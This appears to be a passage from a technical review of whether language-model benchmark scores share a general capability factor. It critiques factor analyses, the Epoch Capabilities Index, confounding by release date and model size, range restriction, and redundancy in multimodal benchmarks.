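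The factors can also depend on which models are tested. Burnell and colleagues tested some models that were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests) and some that weren't. Tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at -0.50 with the text-prediction factor, and this difference probably helped separate the two factors. Maimon and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their data could not show this contrast.

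Neither of the studies with intermediate results is conclusive. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model fitted poorly, which they attributed to the small sample. A Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, gave similar groups. Ilić and Gignac had expected four group factors beneath the general one, but that model produced impossible negative variances. Their final model fits well, but they chose it after seeing the data and allowed three extra correlations between pairs of tests, so it needs to be tested on new AI models.

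### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all building larger versions of similar models, and weakened as they began to specialise. His evidence comes from analysing four benchmarks separately in each of four periods:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
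| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

When he instead added models to a single table in order of release, the share stayed above 90%. He attributes this to the early models, which still dominate the table after newer ones are added. That is plausible, but it means the only evidence for the decline comes from analyzing the periods separately.

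The last period has only four models, too few for parallel analysis of four benchmarks, and Krakauer calls its apparent second factor a descriptive observation. That factor's published eigenvalue, 1.88, is also too high, because the four eigenvalues should add up to 4 and the first factor's 64% share leaves only 1.44 for the other three. The published eigenvalues appear to be n/(n - 1) times what they should be, where n is the number of models. This would also explain why the paper's appendix gives lower values for the middle two periods. Correcting for it lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.88 to 1.41 in the last period and from 1.24 to 0.83 in the first, where the second factor no longer passes Kaiser's rule.

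The best comparison is between the middle two periods on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. The general factor's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%, equivalent to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that size is smaller than its standard error with only seven models per period. The average over all ten pairs is less noisy, but the pairs aren't independent because they use the same models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so scores nearing the maximum on the older benchmarks might have weakened the correlations even if developers hadn't specialised.

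Krakauer also reports a statistically significant change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). He acknowledges that the test compares successive tables that share all but one model, and that it can't distinguish a steady trend from a change in structure.

His other evidence is that the first component's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the five-benchmark table. That change is small, since the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights is 0.99. It is also due to one model, because removing DeepSeek V3 from the full table rotates the weights by almost as much, 5.6 degrees. The general factor may have weakened in 2024, but there is too little data here to establish that.

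### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Standard component analysis needs a complete table, which forces researchers to drop models or fill gaps. ECI avoids this with a model from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. In an exam, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. ECI treats a whole benchmark much like one question:

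expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-slope × (capability - difficulty))).

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Expected scores level off near 100% for models far above that point and near zero for models far below it (or near the score from guessing, on multiple-choice tests). The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between.

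Results from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an older model scores 50% on benchmark X and 12% on benchmark Y, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Solving the equation for each score puts Y's difficulty 20 points above X's. If a newer model scores 50% on Y, its capability is 20 points above the older model's, and its expected score on X is 88%, even if it was never tested on X.

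The example also shows how errors spread. If the older model had scored 18% on Y with a better harness, the gap between the benchmarks would be 15 points instead of 20, and the newer model's estimated capability would fall by 5. In practice, many models link each pair of benchmarks, which reduces the effect of any single error. In late 2025, Epoch AI described a version of the method that combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

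The equation alone doesn't determine the scale. For example, adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty would leave all expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives an ECI only to models with results on at least four benchmarks. Because it estimates all the values together, a model's ECI can change when new results are added for other models.

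ECI's equation assumes that capability has one dimension, so an ECI score isn't evidence that it does. Epoch AI calls this assumption over-simplified. It can be checked by comparing the predicted scores with the real ones, and Epoch AI reports a very good match. But a good overall match is easier to achieve when the models range from very weak to very strong, and it can hide consistent errors on one kind of task.

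Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Because Epoch AI scales each index to the same level as the general one, the indices can show which models are relatively strong in mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at software engineering.

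### What the single number leaves out

One way to look for other abilities is to subtract the first component and see which benchmarks still correlate. When Krakauer did this for his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of -0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs that the general factor had hidden, such as one between knowledge and coding.

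Most of this pattern comes from subtracting the first component. When that component weights all benchmarks almost equally, as it does here, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equally variable remainders, the average correlation would be -1/4, very close to what Krakauer found.

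The pairs of benchmarks that stay positively correlated are more informative. MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) at 0.53. This suggests there are smaller factors in addition to the general one, although the evidence comes from only 19 models.

Epoch AI's component analysis uses a wider range of benchmarks, all created since 2023 and several of them agentic. It includes only models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance, which for standardised scores implies an average correlation of just under 0.5. This is well below the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's correlation study. The newer benchmarks, the use of scores instead of ranks, and the way Epoch AI filled in missing scores might all contribute to the difference.

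The first component's published weights are all positive, and GPQA Diamond has the largest, at 0.30. SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, has a weight of 0.23. OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, and The Agent Company, a simulated office, aren't among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights, so their weights are at most 0.19. By this measure, the general component reflects mathematics, science and coding more than computer operation or office work.

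Those agentic benchmarks do have large weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | Type | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agentic | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agentic | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agentic | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agentic | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | -0.26 |
| VPCT | Vision | -0.28 |
| VideoMME | Vision (video) | -0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than its general level suggests. The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring are all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If so, two models with the same general capability can differ in agentic ability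 because of what their developers worked on.

The component is only borderline significant under parallel analysis. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores might also have strengthened the component. The method estimates each missing score from the five models with the most similar results, which for a Claude model may often be other Claude models. A pattern in a few real Claude scores could then spread to the estimated ones.

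A version of ECI from September 2026 replaces the single capability with a weighted sum of four abilities, and each benchmark has its own four weights. The abilities that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index were among the benchmarks that defined the agentic ability most clearly. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did.

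This is the most direct evidence for a separate agentic dimension, but it is fragile. Only 6% of the table has scores, and the model must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The developers had to require that human experts be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and to assume that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities. But four of the runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale than the other six did, though the results for the leading models were the same.

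Including people in the data also affects the result. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science very hard, while many AI models show the reverse. A single ability scale can't fit both patterns, so some of the improvement in fit from using more than one ability comes from differences between people and AI models rather than differences among AI models.

The weighted sum also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This assumption may be wrong for long tasks, where an agent that plans well can still fail because it misreads a screen. The developers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the estimates did not converge.

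## How release date, model size and choice of models change the correlations

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly across all models even if they are unrelated among models released at the same time. This happens when newer models score higher on both.

Suppose a score matrix covers two benchmarks and two generations of models, with equal numbers of models in each generation. The newer generation averages 20 points higher on both benchmarks. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two benchmarks are uncorrelated.

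The covariance of benchmarks A and B is the average, over all models, of a model's distance from the mean on A times its distance from the mean on B. Each distance has two parts: the model's distance from its own generation's average, and that average's distance from the overall mean. Multiplying out gives four products. The two that mix a within-generation part with a between-generation part average to zero, because distances from a generation's own average cancel out. So

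overall covariance = average covariance within generations + covariance of the generation averages.

The variance of each benchmark splits in the same way. In the example, the covariance within generations is 0. The generation averages lie 10 points above and 10 points below the overall mean on both benchmarks, so their covariance is 10 × 10, or 100. Each benchmark's variance is 25 within generations plus 100 between them, or 125. The overall correlation is therefore 100/125, or 0.8.

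The overall correlation depends only weakly on the correlation within each generation. If the benchmarks correlated at 0.5 within each generation, the overall correlation would be 0.9. If they correlated at -0.5, so that models good at one tended to be worse at the other, it would still be 0.7. The gap between generations matters more. With no correlation within either generation, a gap of 10 points gives an overall correlation of 0.5, and a gap of 5 points gives 0.2.

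The correlation of 0.8 also rests on very little evidence, because both averages rose only once, from one generation to the next. Testing another hundred models from the same two generations would narrow the usual confidence interval, but the data would still cover only that one rise.

Among real models released in the same period, those that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Krakauer calculated the correlations among four benchmarks separately for each of his four release periods, and the average correlations were 0.72, 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43. But each period contains few models, and the earliest lasts four years, long enough to include several generations of models.

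### Range restriction

Narrowing the range of models has the opposite effect. If researchers compare only models within a narrow band of ability, the correlation falls, even if the relationship between the benchmarks is the same throughout. Statisticians call this range restriction. When the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter and the researchers choose models by their scores on A, the new correlation is

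u × r / √(1 - r² + u² × r²),

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of A scores in the narrow group divided by their spread across all models. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the spread halves and to 0.32 if it shrinks to a quarter. Next year's leading models might therefore show a low correlation between two benchmarks even if a single ability drove both.

Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggested that code generation and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But early models have no MMLU-Pro scores, so this pair covers a narrower range of models than most of his other correlations, and this range restriction could explain much of the result.

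The slope of the line relating two benchmarks helps distinguish range restriction from a real difference between generations. Choosing models by their A scores doesn't change the slope, so a 10-point lead on A still goes with the same average lead on B. But in the two-generation example, the slope is 0.8 across all models and 0 within each generation. Noise makes slopes harder to compare because it flattens them most when the models have similar scores.

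Noise can be severe among the best models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) splits saved answers from MathArena, a collection of mathematics competitions, into halves. It examines pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on one half and differed by a single correct answer. The other half ranked 24 pairs in the same order and eight in the opposite order, so the two halves agreed on only 75% of these close pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.5.

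Choosing models by their average score can turn a positive correlation negative. Among models with the same average on benchmarks A and B, any model that does better on A must do worse on B. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal variances and correlate at 0.8. If researchers keep only models whose averages have a third of the original spread, the correlation falls to zero, and at a quarter of the spread it is -0.28. A study limited to models near the top of an overall index could therefore find a trade-off that comes only from the selection.

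### Removing the effect of model size

Size can raise correlations in the same way as release date, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns measured this effect in 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The results describe agreement only among parts of this multiple-choice benchmark, whose puzzles range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

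The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, and correlated the differences. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

This is close to a partial correlation. When all the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between A and B after removing a third variable C is

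(r_AB - r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 - r_AC²) × (1 - r_BC²)).

If size explained 31% of the variance in every subtask, the formula would give (0.64 - 0.31)/(1 - 0.31), or 0.48, for a correlation of 0.64. That is consistent with Kearns's curves, which explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask.

Removing the effect of model size lowers the average correlation by a quarter. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't include the amount of training text. Some may also reflect release date, which Kearns didn't control for.

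To separate size from general ability, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model". It gives every AI model five capabilities and has two equations:

capability = coefficient × ln(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Model size affects capabilities, which affect scores, but neither relationship has to be exact. The transformed score is a logit adjusted for guessing, ln((score - chance)/(1 - score)), where chance is the expected score from guessing.

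Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one factor with 72% of the common variance. The structured model, which transforms the scores and includes model size, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory, but transforming the scores without including size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change comes from the transformation. Size still explains 38% and 55% of the variance in the two large factors.

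Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict scores on a new task. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He modeled how scores on the missing subtask depend on those capabilities, using the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on it, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws (an earlier method that uses principal components as capabilities) and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

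The advantage over the earlier method is weak evidence for the structured model. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of 19 subtasks, but a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. One subtask, about sequences of events, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

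The comparison with parameter count matters more for the general factor. Even excluding the subtask on event sequences, predictions from parameter count have an average error of 2.35, compared with 0.89 for the structured model. Scores on the other subtasks predict a missing score much better than parameter count does, so the subtasks must have something in common besides model size.

### Removing the effect of release date

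Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* controls for release date instead of model size because leading developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard's operator tests every model with the same harness. The leaderboard had 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks after setting a minimum number of scores for each. Four of the benchmarks test paid professional work or tool use. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79.

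Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, although the public deposit came later. Zhu acknowledges that such records are weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp. Zhu predicted that release date would explain at least 30% of the variance in the first factor's scores, and it explained about 50%. Zhu also predicted that removing the effect of date would lower the first factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points.

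To remove the effect of release date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, subtracted it, rescaled what was left, and repeated the factor analysis. When scores are standardised, subtracting the line lowers the covariance of two benchmarks by the product of their correlations with date, as in the numerator of the partial correlation formula. The first factor's share of the variance would fall sharply if the factor were only a trend over time, and would stay the same if it had nothing to do with date.

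The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This was just short of the threshold, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. The 95% interval for the fall runs from -5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large. With one row per base model, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold. Zhu had based the threshold on a fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns's results, misreading it as the effect of removing size. Zhu later corrected the reading but kept the threshold.

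The first factor's share is unstable in these data. Before any adjustment, it is 74.5% in the main table, which has 96 rows, but 90.2% in the table with one row per base model, which has 89. Using ranks instead of scores raises it to 94.5%. The share also depends on the number of factors extracted. These figures use three, although parallel analysis supports only one, and with one factor the share would always be 100%.

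Another result suggests the same instability. Among 58 models with known training compute, removing the effect of date lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, but removing the effects of both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The second fall can be smaller because the share is a ratio, which rises when the adjustment shrinks the other factors proportionally more than the first. Zhu instead argues that later models are also larger, so date and compute divide the variance they have in common, but a regression on both removes at least as much variance from every benchmark as a regression on date alone.

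Parallel analysis found one factor both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, so the benchmarks still have something in common besides a straight-line trend over time. Part of what they share could be a curved trend. For example, if progress sped up on all the benchmarks at once, Zhu's adjustment would leave that curve in the scores.

### A correlation that changes sign

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that MATH and MuSR scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard correlate positively across all models but negatively in a selected set of them. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries.

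| Models | Number | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | about 0.5 |
| Full leaderboard, size removed | 3,502 | 0.32 |
| Selected set | 188 | -0.635 |
| Selected set, size removed | 188 | -0.625 |
| Selected set, 14 to 35 billion parameters | 111 | -0.682 |
| Selected set, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | -0.298 |

All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively across the full leaderboard, but six correlate negatively in the selected set. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal of the correlation between MATH and MuSR largely to the sets' different mixes of model sizes. But controlling for size leaves the two correlations far apart, which would not happen if size were the main cause. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or training styles may also contribute.

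Model size does affect the correlations between some other pairs in the selected set. The correlation between GPQA and MATH goes from -0.34 to -0.58 after removing the effect of size, presumably because larger models do better on both tests, which hid part of the negative relationship.

How the 188 models were selected could explain the reversal. Sha and Zhao describe them as all the models with publicly available subtask scores, and say that the set over-represents well-known models. But Kearns collected subtask scores for 4,395 models on the same leaderboard, although only for BIG-Bench Hard. If well-known models have similar average scores, choosing them would lower the correlations.

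Differences between model families could have the same effect. Suppose one family scores 20 points higher than another on MATH and 20 points lower on MuSR, and scores within each family have a spread of 5 points and no correlation. The calculation used for two generations then gives a correlation of -0.8 across the two families combined. If a few families supply most of the 188 models, the published confidence interval of -0.71 to -0.54 is also too narrow.

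Some correlations barely depend on which models are included. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96 both on the full leaderboard and in the selected set, and between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined. A correlation that stays high across subgroups is better evidence that two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing than a single high correlation across a mixed group of models.

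The sign of the correlation also matters when ranking models by an average score. If two standardised benchmarks correlate at r, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + r)/2). For MATH and MuSR, this value is about 0.87 across the full leaderboard but only 0.42 in the selected set, where the average would predict performance on either test poorly.

Sha and Zhao also sorted all 4,576 models by average score and measured effective dimensionality in groups of 500. This measure is 1 when all six benchmarks rank the models the same way and 6 when the benchmarks are unrelated. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. If the benchmarks' scores have equal variances, these values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, ignoring their signs.

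Sha and Zhao think the rise among the strongest models probably reflects differences in how developers train them. Range restriction could also explain it, because each group covers a different range of average scores. They rescaled the benchmarks within each group to rule out ceiling effects on the spread of scores, but rescaling doesn't change a correlation, so it can't undo range restriction.

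### When to leave date in

Adjusting for release date also removes the effect of real progress, because newer models have newer data, better algorithms and more refined training. Zhu stresses that the adjustment doesn't treat these improvements as noise. Whether to adjust for release date depends on the question being studied.

A buyer choosing between two models from the same generation in the earlier example might find that one leads by 5 points on A. The slope across all models predicts a 4-point lead on B, but the slope within the generation is zero, so the lead on A is no reason to expect a lead on B. The buyer needs the correlation among models of the same generation. Zhu makes the same point about leaderboards, which rank models released months apart largely by how recent they are.

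A forecaster who used the correlation among models released around the same time to predict how the next generation will do on B would go wrong. They would conclude that another 20-point rise on A has no connection with B, even though B rose by 20 points the last time A did. The forecaster needs the part of the correlation that adjusting for release date removes.

That part is also weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise over the same years correlate strongly, whatever their causes. Even thousands of models from five generations give only four changes between generations to compare. The evidence would be stronger if B improved unusually fast in the same periods as A, since a steady rise in both can't produce that pattern.

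Correlations between benchmarks also depend on how much the models differ in size. Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of similar size to check MATH and MuSR separately. Someone moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one can expect both scores to improve.

| Question | Models to compare | Correlation to use |
|---|---|---|
| Which current model will do better on B? | Models released within a few months of one another | Within that group |
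| Would a larger model do better on B? | Different sizes in the same family | Across sizes, without removing size |
| Will B rise with A over several years? | Leading models from successive periods | Across periods, without removing date |
| Do A and B have anything in common besides size and date? | Models from many unrelated families | Partial correlation with both removed |

None of these correlations can establish that A and B have a common cause. If newer models are better because one general ability has grown, controlling for release date removes most of the variation in that ability, so the remaining correlation could be low even though the ability is real. If developers instead improved separate skills on the same schedule, controlling for date correctly removes a misleading correlation. A correlation that remains after controlling for date is also ambiguous, because a developer with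 a larger budget might train its models harder for every test.

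## Correlations among multimodal benchmarks

A question in a multimodal benchmark can require several abilities, such as recognising objects in an image, reading text in it, knowing the subject and reasoning in language. Two such benchmarks may therefore correlate because they require the same knowledge or reasoning, even if they test entirely different visual abilities.

Some questions don't require the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The question asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with the state highlighted, but anyone who knows the capital can answer without the map.

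Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its score without the images plus an independent gain from seeing them. Across models, the scores without images have a standard deviation of 8 points and correlate at 0.9 between the benchmarks. The gains have a standard deviation of 4 points and are uncorrelated. The total scores on each benchmark then have a variance of 64 + 16 = 80, and their covariance is 0.9 × 64 = 57.6. The correlation is 57.6 / 80 = 0.72, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73, even though the benchmarks have no visual ability in common.

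An early attempt to sort these benchmarks came with Cambrian-1, a family of multimodal models from 2024. Its developers used principal component analysis to form four groups: general, knowledge, text and charts, and vision-centric. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, used the same groups to study vision encoders, the parts of a model that convert an image into a form its language model can use. They replaced the output of each of the four encoders in the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1 with zeros, one at a time, and measured the share of accuracy the model lost. The difference in this loss between the most and least important encoder was 73 percentage points on text and charts, 22 on vision-centric benchmarks, 12 on knowledge and 4 on general benchmarks.

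The small gap on general benchmarks could mean that the encoders supply much the same information, as Wang and colleagues conclude, or that those benchmarks need little information from the image. Removing one encoder at a time can't distinguish these explanations. The gap also depends on the model, and was 85 points for another model, Eagle-X4 8B Plus. In more recent data, some visual tests also differ from the rest, with VPCT and VideoMME having negative weights on Epoch AI's second component.

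### Redundancy among weak and strong models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, measured how much the parts of a multimodal benchmark overlap. They used results for more than 100 models from VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for running such models on many benchmarks. Their most detailed analysis covers MMBench, which divides its questions into skills such as reading text, recognising celebrities and judging spatial relationships. They ranked the models on each skill and defined a skill's redundancy as its average correlation with the others:

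redundancy = (sum of the skill's correlations with the other skills) / (m - 1),

where m is the number of skills. The redundancy of the whole benchmark is the average over its skills. For example, if skills A and B correlate at 0.8, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.3, the redundancies are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.5, and the benchmark's is 0.6.

The researchers compared the 50 models with the highest overall MMBench scores to the 50 with the lowest. Among the weakest 50, most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6, and nearly every skill was much more redundant than among the strongest 50. AI2D (questions about science diagrams) and SEED-Bench (general image understanding) showed the same pattern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the order in which models acquire skills. Weak models lack the basics, so improving the basics raises every skill together. Strong models already have the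 basics and differ in how well they handle harder tasks.

Range restriction would also lower the correlations among the strongest models if their scores were closer together, and another of the study's results suggests they were. The researchers drew random subsets of questions and checked how well each subset reproduced the ranking from the whole benchmark. For the weakest 50 models, far fewer questions were enough to reach a correlation of 0.95, as expected if their scores were further apart. Some very weak models may also do badly on every skill for a reason unrelated to vision, such as not answering in the required format. The pattern was different on the text benchmarks that Sha and Zhao studied, where agreement was highest among upper-middle models and lower at both ends.

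Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out models that do badly at everything, because including them inflates redundancy. That makes sense when designing a benchmark to separate the leading models, but a forecaster who wants to know whether skills have risen together needs the weak models too.

The same study found that researchers could drop at least half the questions from most of the 18 benchmarks it examined and still rank the models almost identically. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the remaining questions are also part of the full benchmark. If all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, scores on a random half of the questions would still correlate with scores on the full benchmark at about 0.71. Predicting the models' actual scores to a comparable standard required more than 90% of the questions.

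The researchers also compared four benchmarks of mathematics with images, using 37 models. The correlations weren't very strong, and MathVista had the lowest. Between 30% and 40% of its questions fall outside traditional mathematics and cover things such as charts, scientific figures and ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed the general image questions, MathVista's correlations with the other three rose significantly. They rose again when the researchers also removed questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Shortening a test usually adds noise and lowers its correlations, so the increases are good evidence that MathVista's mix of questions had lowered its correlations with the other benchmarks.

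### What is left after removing a common dimension

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte et al., 2026) tested 45 openly available models on 13 tasks based on images of document pages. The tasks include transcribing the text, listing the people and places it names, answering questions about tables, and translating the page. The documents are in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

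The average correlation between tasks was 0.66. For each pair of tasks, the researchers then calculated a partial correlation that controls for a model's average score on the other 11. The average fell to 0.09, and they concluded that the tasks measure separable skills.

A single common ability would produce almost the same number. Suppose one dimension accounts for everything the tasks share and affects them all equally, so that every pair correlates at r. The squared correlation between one task and the average of k others is then k × r² / (1 + (k - 1) × r). Putting this into the formula for a partial correlation and simplifying gives

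partial correlation = r / (1 + k × r).

With r = 0.66 and k = 11, the result is 0.08. The result is above zero because an average of 11 tasks measures the common dimension imperfectly, so controlling for the average doesn't fully remove that dimension. The result hardly depends on r. It is 0.07 if the tasks correlate at 0.3 and 0.08 if they correlate at 0.9. The fall to 0.09 is therefore not evidence against a single dimension.

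Comparing pairs of tasks gives better evidence for separate skills. Gabburo and colleagues had sorted the tasks into families, such as classification and question answering. The seven pairs within a family had an average partial correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other 71. If a single dimension affected all tasks equally, both averages would be about 0.08. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, a difference this large appeared only 0.9% of the time. So there are probably some narrower abilities in addition to the general one.

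However, a few unusual models may account for part of that difference. A small model called dots.ocr, built to transcribe documents, responds to every request by listing the page's layout. It scores below 1% on both classification tasks, while EuroVLM 9B and Ovis2.5, which have similar averages on the other 11 tasks, score between 51% and 71%. Because dots.ocr scores so far below what its other results predict on both tasks, it raises their partial correlation.

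Another transcription model, Nanonets-OCR-s, is a clearer example of how reading a page and using its contents can be separate skills. It ranks second of the 45 models at copying out text, with 81.8%, but scores only 19.7% on listing named entities and 32.8% on translation.

None of this identifies the common dimension. It could be vision, because every task starts from an image, or language, because almost every task requires the model to understand or write text. It could also be the model's generation. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, include three generations with about 2 billion parameters each:

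| Score (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out text | 43.9 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Questions about tables | 44.9 | 53.4 | 66.3 |
| Summarising | 35.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| Translation | 24.1 | 26.7 | 43.5 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 35.3 | 48.1 | 55.4 |

Qwen3.5 beats Qwen2-VL on all 13 tasks at about the same size. The newer model may be better at vision or language, or may have had more training on documents. Controlling for a model's average score removes these influences together, so we can't tell from the remaining correlation of 0.09 which of them mattered.

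The scoring probably also favors Qwen models, because a larger Qwen3.5 model wrote most of the reference answers. Gabburo and colleagues found that Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. The advantage averaged 8.7 points on tasks that compare a model's answer with a reference answer, but only 2.7 on the two tasks where wording matters less, so some of it probably comes from writing like the model that wrote the references. Since 17 of the 45 models are Qwen models, a gap of 7.8 points would account for about 14% of the variance in average scores, which means shared style can explain only a small part of the common dimension.

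### Testing without the image

To find out whether two benchmarks test the same visual ability, researchers can run each model on both, with and without the images. A model's image gain on a benchmark is its score with images minus its score without them. The researchers then correlate the scores without images between the two benchmarks, and separately correlate the gains.

In the example at the start of this section, these correlations would be 0.9 for the scores without images and 0 for the gains. If the figures for the two parts were swapped, the correlations would be 0 and 0.9, which would suggest a shared visual ability. The ordinary correlation would be 0.72 in both cases. If newer models are better at both language and vision, both correlations could be high, so the researchers would also need to repeat the calculation using only models released at about the same time.

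Image gains are harder to interpret than ordinary scores:

- A model that scores 90% without images can gain at most 10 points, while one that scores 50% can gain 50. Strong language models may therefore have small gains on both benchmarks, which would make the gains correlate even without a shared visual ability.
- Subtracting one score from another adds noise. With 300 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of a gain is about 4 points if the errors are independent. That is as large as the spread of true gains in the example, so even perfectly correlated gains would show a correlation of only about 0.5.
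- Many questions need both the image and the text, so a gain can reflect language ability as well as vision.

Showing the model an image from a different question is a useful second check because some models may respond strangely when an image is missing. The swapped image keeps the format the same, but it can also mislead a model that relies on what it sees. A lower score with swapped images than with no images may therefore be a sign that the model uses images more.

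Zhang, Zeng and colleagues collected much of the data this test needs, but they used it to classify individual questions, not to recalculate correlations between benchmarks. They ran 14 models on ScienceQA, SEED-Bench and MMMU (college-level questions in many subjects) under four conditions: with the complete input, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. They also swapped images and text between questions, but only to create bad questions for their method to detect.

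To check the classifications, the researchers asked people to answer 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Five people answered each question from the image and options alone, and five from the question text and options alone. If at least three of the five in a group were right, the researchers counted the information that group saw as sufficient.

| Sufficient to answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Image or question | The capital of Wyoming, with the state highlighted on a map |
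| Question only | The colour of a sidewalk, which people can guess is gray |
| Image only | The kind of shoes a man is wearing |
| Neither alone | The colour of the chair next to a blue couch |

Guessing makes some of these labels unreliable. If five people guess independently on a question with two options, there is a 50% chance that at least three will be right. With four options, the chance is about 10%. One ScienceQA example that the researchers class as answerable from the text has only two options, black rockfish and sea otter.

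The automatic method combines the models' answers with an estimate of how much information the image and text each contain. It matched the human label for 61% of questions on average, compared with 25% for random labels. Its accuracy was 69% on SEED-Bench, 61% on ScienceQA and 55% on MMMU.

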